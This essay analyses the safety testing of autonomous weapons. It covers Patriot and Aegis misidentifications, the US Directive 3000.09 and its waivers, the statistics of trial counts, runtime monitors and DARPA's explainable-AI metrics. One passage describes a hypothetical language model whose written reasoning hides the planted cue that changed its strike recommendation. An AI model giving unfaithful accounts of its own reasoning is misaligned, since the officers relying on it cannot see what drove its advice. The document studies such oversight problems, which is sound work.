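After White's death, the Air Force took the quickest remedy and barred the Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, unless it authorised each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to get authorisation, so Hawley says the decision in effect took the Patriots out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

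After the shootdowns, the British recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Army added more oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot training was not much longer than before and that crews still changed jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

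For the Patriot itself, the Defense Science Board mainly recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is much less hopeful that this would work, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening at the right moment. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding also doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. The Tornado's IFF was not working, and an extra operator in the control station would not have changed that.

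### How the Navy ran Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships with similar technology, to isolate the effect of organisation. Both systems can identify a track, decide that it is a threat and fire without human input, but the Navy relied more on human judgement. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Crews can also automate IFF queries, identification and the removal of stray tracks separately, whereas Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

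A 1991 Navy training document warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it told them to assume the contact was an enemy. A sailor who followed that advice with one minute to decide might well have shot down the Tornado too.

Relying on people had already failed in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending to attack. Arkin attributed the mistake partly to scenario fulfilment, while later studies that Ding cites put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. The screens did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so sailors had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during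 a battle. An engineer on the project had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for displaying the rate of change.

The record supports Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that either approach can fail. The record does not show which approach is safer, because that would require counts of flights and engagements for Aegis like those the Board gave for the Patriot.

A month after their study appeared, another Aegis cruiser made a mistake much like the Patriot shootdowns. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, after mistaking them for Houthi missiles. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The captain decided to shoot. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), sailors had labelled the jets "unknown" and wrongly believed that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working.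 The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

### Crew, doctrine and traffic

The worked example also shows how much safety depends on things outside the weapon. With four false alarms per enemy missile, 81% of alarms are false. If planners route nine in ten friendly aircraft away from the battery, that share falls to about 30% with the same software, radar and missile. If the aircraft instead keep their old routes but working IFF replies clear 95% of the false alarms, it falls to about 17%.

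A useful safety test of a Patriot would therefore need crews with ordinary training, using the mode and firing rules they would use in war. It would also need a realistic mix of friendly and enemy traffic, some aircraft with broken IFF, and several batteries operating close together. The results should give the rate of false engagements both per friendly flight and per attack, because for the same month the first was one in 20,000 and the second was 18%. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado could have met a release criterion that covered only how well the software classifies tracks.

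Any comparison with people requires the same information. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one piloted Kuwaiti jet was probably responsible. Using that incident as a human baseline would require knowing how many friendly aircraft Kuwaiti pilots had encountered and correctly left alone, and under what conditions.

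## The United States' approval rule and how its testers measure safety

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, and revised in January 2023. It sets conditions that a weapon must meet before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. It prohibits no type of weapon, though Heyns praised the original version as "a form of moratorium". A government that wanted release criteria for a pause could start from the directive's conditions, so it matters how precise they are and whether testers can tell when a weapon meets them.

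### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander's decision about when and where to launch a weapon could meet the requirement.

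Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would have had difficulty meeting that requirement, since an officer could order launchers to "ready" without realising that the software would then fire.

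Three senior officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, the officials examine designs and plans, including whether the weapon's way of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else in the area. Before fielding, they must confirm that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, lawyers have finished their review, and developers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. They must also confirm that there is a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

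None of these conditions includes an error rate. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but contains none itself. A single threshold would make little sense for both an anti-ship missile over open ocean and a drone over a town. But unless the Pentagon publishes a threshold for each weapon, outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon passed because it is safe or because its test was easy.

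An "unintended engagement" also differs from a false engagement because it depends on what commanders intended. If a commander mistakes a wedding for a gathering of fighters and sends a drone to attack it, the drone hits its intended target but kills people who were not lawful targets.

### Exemptions, waivers and secrecy

Semi-autonomous weapons, including last-mile drones, are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by firing at objects rather than people. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably be exempt, despite its record. Exempt weapons still need testing. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

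The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The text sets no time limit on waivers, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. This works well enough for a missile that gets a new seeker every ten years. But when a company retrains a drone's image recognition every few weeks, each change may be too small to count as substantial, even if a year of changes produces a very different weapon.

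The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise officials, but no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The public cannot check how strictly officials apply the rule. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declines to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Heyns had already complained that the public could not check states' legal reviews.

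### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to complete it, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The government appears not to have publicly announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force and nobody outside the government can say what the update will change.

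The Pentagon could also have issued an update quietly. It approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

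The memorandum contains some clues about the update. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure the systems are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance even outside its intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for machine learning. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing national security AI, and calls for a plan that includes an AI test range.

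Outside experts want the update to settle what counts as a weapon. Tan argued in July 2026 for tighter definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes extending the directive to software that assigns targets to many drones at once. It argues that such software increasingly makes the decision to strike, so a review that covers only the drone misses the most important part. The argument seems right, but the extension would make testing harder because the software's behaviour depends on every sensor and drone connected to it.

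### What a clean test record shows

The directive's phrase "sufficient confidence" can have an exact meaning. Suppose the threshold for the imaginary tank hunter is one false engagement per 1,000 civilian vehicles it meets. Testers fly it past *n* civilian vehicles, and it attacks none. If its true error rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

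Trials with no mistakes over 300 vehicles therefore show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 vehicles, or more if any mistakes occur during the trials.

| False engagements during the trials | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 95,000 |
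| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 126,000 |

The last column corresponds to the rate at which Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Testers would need 60,000 flights without a mistake just to show that a new system was no worse than that.

A weapon that meets the threshold can easily fail such a test. If the tank hunter's true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, it has only a 22% chance of encountering 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false engagement. Testers who want such a weapon to have a good chance of passing have to plan a longer trial that allows a few false engagements.

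An unsafe weapon can also pass by luck. One that errs on average once in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If its maker could repeat the series ten times and report only the best result, that chance would rise to 40%. A release criterion should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and count all of them.

Comparing a weapon with soldiers takes a similar effort. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong target in 3 of every 100 attacks and a machine in 2. An experimenter would need about 3,800 attacks by each, under the same conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

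### Why 3,000 trials may not be enough

The calculation assumes that every trial is an independent sample from the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose testers make their 3,000 passes over the same ten trucks. If the software misreads one model of truck, it will probably do so on every pass, and if it reads all ten correctly, the testers have learned little about an eleventh. They have sampled ten trucks rather than 3,000, so the upper bound on the error rate for new trucks is about 26%.

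A large test may still include few encounters in difficult conditions. If 2,900 of the encounters take place in clear weather and 100 in fog, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate in fog is below about 3%. If an army then flew half its missions in fog, its overall error rate could be 1.5%, 15 times the threshold, even with no errors in the test.

Software updates cause another problem, because the 3,000 encounters are strictly evidence only about the version tested. If testers manage 50 encounters a day and developers release a new version every two weeks, each version gets only 700 encounters. Some of the old evidence will usually still be relevant, but retraining a learned model can change its behaviour in situations the developers never meant to affect. The directive requires new tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, which is much less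 than repeating the original trials.

An enemy that adapts makes this problem worse. Suppose the tank hunter mistakes a bus for a tank only when a particular pattern of netting covers the roof, which happens to one bus in 100,000. Random trials would almost never find this fault. An enemy that discovered it could put the netting on many buses, to waste the attacker's drones or to discredit the attacker. An average error rate is then of little use, because the enemy has some control over how often the rare case occurs.

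### The guidebook's methods for finding faults

Pentagon testers have methods that reduce these problems. In September 2025, the office for developmental testing, which oversees tests of weapons still in design, published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The guidebook is advisory. It acknowledges that requirements for autonomous systems are often too vague to test and that opaque software's performance in untested situations is unknown. It covers only systems that act physically, so it excludes software that merely recommends targets to an officer.

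Testers first have to choose which situations to try. Varying the time of day (4 settings), weather (5), terrain (6), type of vehicle (10), altitude (5) and camouflage (4) gives 24,000 combinations. Statistical design can cut this to not many more than 60 flights that still include every *pair* of settings at least once, such as every vehicle type on every terrain. These flights would probably miss a fault that appears only with a certain truck in snow at dusk. Testers can also search for failures by finding a situation where the software is uncertain and varying it slightly until the software fails.

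Testing a drone on deliberately hard cases helps find failures, but it does not measure how often they would occur in war. A drone that fails in 20 of 100 such cases could still have a tiny error rate in war. A programme needs both tests that find failures and tests that measure how often they occur, and a report on it should keep the two sets of results apart.

A computer can simulate a million missions in the time it takes to prepare a few real ones, and zero errors in a million independent runs puts the error rate below 3 in a million. But that limit applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator draws wet roads badly, it may never show the reflection that confuses the real camera. Testers therefore need to fly some of the simulated missions for real and check that the weapon behaves the same way. The guidebook recommends combining simulation with live trials, and a mixed trial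 might put a real aircraft against simulated opponents.

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon fail with decoys, jamming, false signals or altered appearances. The most useful results may be how long the team took, what its tricks cost and what it knew about the software. A weapon that a few soldiers can fool in an afternoon with plastic sheeting is not ready, even if it passed 3,000 random trials. If the team fails to fool the weapon, that is weaker evidence that it is ready, because a real enemy has more time and more people.

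The guidebook also recommends recording the system's internal decisions as well as its actions, which it calls *cognitive instrumentation*. Suppose the tank hunter flies past a bus without attacking. It may have recognised the bus, or it may not have detected it, in which case it might attack the next bus it notices. A record of what the software detected and how it labelled each object would show which of these happened, but it would not explain why a learned model chose a label.

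### Runtime monitors and approval by task

Some dangers are easier to prevent than to rule out by testing. A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separately checked program that overrides a complex one when it nears a forbidden state. The guidebook calls this approach "runtime assurance". F-16 fighters already carry one to avoid collisions with the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots, including one who had passed out.

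A monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a drone must leave its permitted area less than once in 100,000 flights. Showing that directly would take about 300,000 flights without a violation. If a monitor turns the drone back at the boundary, testers could instead test the main software and the monitor separately. They would need about 300 trials to show that the main software heads for the boundary on fewer than 1 in 100 flights, and about 3,000 to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100,000, at a confidence of roughly 90% because either estimate could be wrong. This works only if the two programs fail independently. If both rely on satellite navigation, an enemy who jams or falsifies the signal can defeat both.

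Monitors are well suited to the directive's limits on time and area, because a simple program can check a clock and a position. They help much less with telling a bus from a tank, because a monitor that could do that reliably would need its own image recognition and would be about as hard to test as the software it supervised.

*Task-based certification* approves a system for one job at a time, much as a pilot qualifies separately to fly at night. Testers might first approve the tank hunter for daylight attacks on armoured columns in open desert, and consider farmland only after more trials. This keeps the number of conditions manageable and matches the form a release criterion should take. The approach is weakest during a war, when a commander whose drones are approved only for the desert may face an enemy in a village. The directive tells commanders to use weapons consistently with their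 testing and approval, but the drone will usually still operate in the village.

### The X-62A

The United States has tested machine-learning software in flight on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified so that experimental software could fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme with the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Developers trained the software in simulation by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn higher scores.

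In December 2022, the software flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, fighting simulated opponents with simulated weapons from a variety of starting positions. The team reported no major problems but noticed differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the software flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the software off. DARPA said in 2024 that they never had to do so during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

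DARPA counted 21 test flights over this period. Even if each flight were an independent trial of the same software, 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent with a takeover rate of up to 13% per flight. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during this time, so very few flights tested the same version. The trial therefore cannot show that the software is safer than a pilot. It did show that engineers can revise learned flight software quickly and keep it within the safety rules that human pilots follow in training.

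The trial also did not test the hardest part of an autonomous weapon's job, which is picking out the right target. The software had only one aircraft to fight and did not have to distinguish it from airliners, because everybody knew where it was.

### The Navy's drone boats

In 2025, the US Navy had a series of accidents while testing small uncrewed boats off California. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May, more than a dozen of over 30 boats rejected their commands, and their fail-safe stopped them in the water as designed. The stopped boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them away. Sailors later warned in a report that the problems could lead to deaths.

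In June, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain survived. In July, one drone boat stalled during a demonstration and another drove into its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters, which obtained video of that collision, reported that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' control systems and another company's autonomy software.

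These accidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the public reports leave out how many hours the boats ran and how many times they passed each other safely. They are more useful as evidence of how to design tests. Stopping is a reasonable fail-safe for a boat alone on open water, but a poor one for a boat in the path of others. Testing each boat by itself could have missed this problem, just as testing one Patriot radar would have missed the ghost tracks. Likewise, communication failures between two companies' software may appear only when the complete system runs.

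The accidents also happened during tests, which is where they should happen. Nobody died, and the Navy learned about the faults before a war. A pause that covered testing, as Heyns's did, would have prevented the accidents but also kept the Navy from discovering the faults.

### Cuts to the test office

Developers have reason to want their weapon to pass, so Congress created the independent Pentagon office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee tests under realistic conditions. The office's duties under Directive 3000.09 include reviewing test plans for major weapons and judging whether autonomous ones have met the standards for realistic testing.

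On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. These supposedly made it harder for the Pentagon to get the best systems to troops quickly. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

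On those figures, the office lost about half its staff. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Authorised civilian posts fell more sharply, from 126 to 30, though the office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Staff worried that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

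Weapons must still be tested despite the cuts, because the directive applies whether or not this office oversees them. But without the office's oversight, a military service could be the only judge of a weapon it wants to buy. Army tests before 2003 found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for missiles, and the Army did not fix the fault. An outside office might not have forced the Army to fix it, but a public report would have made the fault harder to ignore.

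By August 2026, the office had removed its annual reports from its public website (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real concern, since AI is very good at that kind of work. However, the office also removed years of older reports that anyone could already have copied, and critics see the decision as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight. The two Democratic lawmakers who protested, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, had already called the staff cuts "dangerous" in October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025).

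A secret test programme might still protect American troops and civilians abroad, if the testers are competent and commanders listen to them, but it would not persuade rival governments to end a pause.

### Faster fielding and the testers' worries

The best argument for faster approval is that delay can also kill people, such as soldiers at a base still waiting for drone defences. Under a September 2026 Hegseth memo on counter-drone systems, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials must grant interim approval while the remaining documentation is completed. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

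Some of this is sensible, because a second service learns little by repeating an identical review. But much depends on what counts as a material change and as manageable risk. Suppose a counter-drone gun has ignored 300 friendly drones in a row, which puts its error rate below about 1 in 100. A unit that then met 500 friendly drones could expect to shoot down as many as five without contradicting the test. That may be acceptable if the alternative is an undefended base, but not if the gun could make the same mistake with a helicopter.

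CSIS argues more broadly for speed, saying that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. The point about learning is strong, since no test range can reproduce an enemy whose life depends on fooling the weapon. But CSIS proposes to run the early experiments in American training exercises and to systematically evaluate where the software fails before giving it more autonomy. A pause that allowed testing could permit nearly all of this work.

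Other plans rely more on combat to test weapons. A letter of 19 October 2026 by Owen West and Max Strasiser describes Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme to speed up its adoption of robotic weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to drop. Combat will probably show quickly whether a drone can find tanks despite jamming. False engagements are much harder to detect in combat, because the attacker often cannot inspect the wreck and may never learn who was inside.

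Learning from weapons in use therefore requires somebody to keep checking them. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether theirs would be monitored continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But the Pentagon's responsible-AI division, which helps teach project teams its guidelines, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

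## DARPA's explainable AI programme and the measurement of explanations

A count of false engagements shows how often a weapon errs, but not why. In May 2017 DARPA began a four-year programme to develop machine-learning software that could explain its outputs to users. The researchers also had to find a way to distinguish good explanations from ones that merely sound good. Anyone who wants to make explainability a condition for ending a pause needs to do the same.

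### What DARPA wanted and how it tested for it

The military reason for the programme, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), is that machines unable to explain their decisions will be less effective. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and let users understand how they will behave in future. DARPA (2025) expresses these aims as things a user should be able to say, such as "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you".

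Eleven teams from universities and companies built the software. Five worked only on tools for analysts who search through images, video and text, three worked only on autonomous systems such as simulated drones, and three worked on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

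The teams tried three broad approaches. Some changed the learned model so that its internal parts matched things people recognise. Raytheon BBN's system, for example, could report that it had labelled an object a bicycle because the object had two wheels and handlebars. Others used models whose structure people can read, such as decision trees. A third group varied a model's inputs and observed how its outputs changed, without examining its internal parts.

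DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate kinds of model tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that they call notional, so it doesn't show measured results. If the trade-off is real, a more explainable weapon might also attack the wrong target more often.

The experiments had four conditions. People did a task using the new software with full explanations, partial explanations or none, or using a standard system without explanations. The last condition is easy to overlook, but it shows whether the new software is better than the standard system. For example, analysts might find 75 of 100 hidden trucks with the new software alone, 80 with its explanations, and 85 with the standard system. The explanations would have helped, but the analysts would still have done better with the standard system.

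The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018. Gunning and Aha, writing during the programme, report that one team's initial studies showed substantially better task performance, but they give no figure. Another team, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), concluded that explanations must be highly tailored to their scenario. If so, a display that helps an analyst search video may be useless to a soldier supervising drones, and each weapon would need its own trial.

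Research outside the programme is mixed too. Haag's meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes a literature in which some studies found that explanations improved people's decisions and others found little effect or harm. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports one encouraging result from mushroom hunting, where visual explanations of an AI's identifications led people to trust it more appropriately and make more correct decisions. But a mushroom hunter can compare the mushroom itself with what is on the screen and take as long as necessary, which an officer looking at a blurred vehicle usually cannot do.

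### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, psychologists in the programme, wrote a guide to measuring explanations, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). It separates the quality of an explanation, as independent judges see it, from the user's satisfaction with it. It measures satisfaction with a questionnaire about, for instance, whether the explanation has enough detail and seems complete.

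To test the questionnaire, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few volunteers, this large difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details, so even a clear result would have shown only that people notice a poor explanation. With a weapon, a polished explanation that is false is the greater danger.

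Hoffman and colleagues warn that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that an explanation can reinforce a mistaken idea of how a system works. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. They therefore recommend using several measures together. For a weapon, the three most useful are probably faithfulness, prediction and appropriate reliance.

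### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the output. Suppose the imaginary tank hunter labels a vehicle "tank" with a confidence of 0.93 and produces a heat map that highlights the turret. A tester paints over the turret in the picture and runs the software again. If the confidence falls to 0.30, but painting over other patches of the same size leaves it at about 0.90, the software probably relied on the turret. A simple faithfulness score is the difference between the two drops in confidence, averaged over many pictures. For this picture, the difference is 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60.

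If painting over the turret also leaves the confidence at 0.90, the score is zero and the heat map is wrong about the cause, however sensible it looks. The tester might then find that painting over the mud around the tracks reduces the confidence to 0.25.

Charles River Analytics, one of DARPA's teams, used a similar method with whole concepts that people would recognise. It systematically included or removed a concept, recorded the effect on the software, and built a causal model from the results. It demonstrated the method on software that detects pedestrians.

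Different faithfulness tests can disagree. A *deletion* test removes the parts of a picture that the explanation ranks as most important and measures how quickly the software's confidence falls. An *insertion* test starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds those parts back. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks explanation methods on these and other tests, and one method that came fifth on insertion came fourteenth on deletion. Part of the difficulty is that a picture with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may confuse the software. A release criterion that required "faithful explanations" would have to name the test, or developers could pick the one on which their product scored best.

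A faithful explanation can also reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong feature. If a classifier uses mud to identify a tank, a heat map that highlights the mud is more useful to a tester than one that highlights the turret, because it exposes the fault.

An army might use language models to sort intelligence reports and suggest targets. These models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. But a model generates those sentences in the same way as any other text, so they may leave out whatever determined the answer.

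Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a cue. For example, they could take 100 reports about buildings that the model recommends not striking, and add a line to each saying that a senior analyst has already approved the strike. If the model changes its recommendation in 40 cases but its written reasoning mentions the analyst in only 12 of them, the reasoning is faithful about this cue 30% of the time. In the other 28 cases, an officer would read about suspicious vehicles and night-time visits but not about the line that changed the recommendation. Training the model to mention senior analysts would fix the problem for this cue, but perhaps not for others.

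### Prediction

Another way to test whether people understand a system is to ask them what it will do next. Hoffman and colleagues suggest showing users new cases, having them predict the output, and asking how confident they are and why. The cases should include both typical and unusual ones.

When attacks are rare, the total number of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well operators understand the weapon. Suppose operators watch 100 new scenes and predict whether the tank hunter will attack the vehicle in each, and it attacks in 10. An operator who always answers "no" is right 90 times without understanding anything. One who foresees 6 of the 10 attacks and wrongly expects 3 others is right only 93 times, but is the only one of the two who could have warned anybody about an attack. Testers should therefore report separately the share of attacks that operators foresaw (60% for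 the second operator) and the share of their warnings that proved correct (6 of 9, or 67%).

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues also warn that traditional ways of scoring users' predictions can mislead. In a study with 69 participants, they used a measure called "Loss in Value" to find out which users an explanation had helped, and when. The idea is that some wrong predictions are worse than others. If a drone attacks the right-hand of two adjacent tanks, an operator who expected it to attack the left-hand one understands it far better than an operator who expected it to fly home.

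People can also learn to predict a machine by watching it. To show that explanations improved people's predictions, experimenters need a comparison group that has spent as long with the machine but has seen no explanations.

None of these scores has a passing mark. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate would be poor for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome and miraculous for one who operates on spines. They write that "metrics come from policy", meaning that policy sets the thresholds. Researchers can measure how many attacks operators foresee, but governments would have to decide how many are enough.

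### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. It applies when a person approves or can stop each attack. To measure it, testers need to know the right answer in every case and calculate separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 80 enemy vehicles and 20 civilian ones. Officers who see only the picture and the label accept 72 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. The developers then have the software explain each label by circling the supposed gun barrel and describing it in a confident sentence. On the civilian vehicles, it circles a ladder or a roof rack and labels it a barrel. Officers now accept 78 of the enemy vehicles, but also 15 of the civilian ones.

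| Explanation | Enemy vehicles accepted (of 80) | Civilian vehicles accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Share of attacks on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 8 | 84 | 10% |
| Convincing | 78 | 15 | 83 | 16% |
| Revealing | 74 | 3 | 91 | 4% |

The number of correct decisions barely changes, so overall accuracy alone would not reveal the harm. The officers would probably also rate the new display as more satisfying. In the last row, the explanation instead shows an enlarged view of the part of the picture the software relied on, and officers can see for themselves that it is a ladder.

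### Two experiments on taking advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people respond to advice about military targets. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants saw each picture for 7 or 10 seconds, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After answering, most received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

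They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The pattern suggests that a short course on AI could make soldiers more credulous, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

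The 23% measures how much the advice influenced participants, and only part of that influence was automation bias, because changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" AI was wrong about half the time. Participants did little better in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 where guessing would give 2.5, so many had little reason to stick with their first answer.

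*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring reliance properly. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%.

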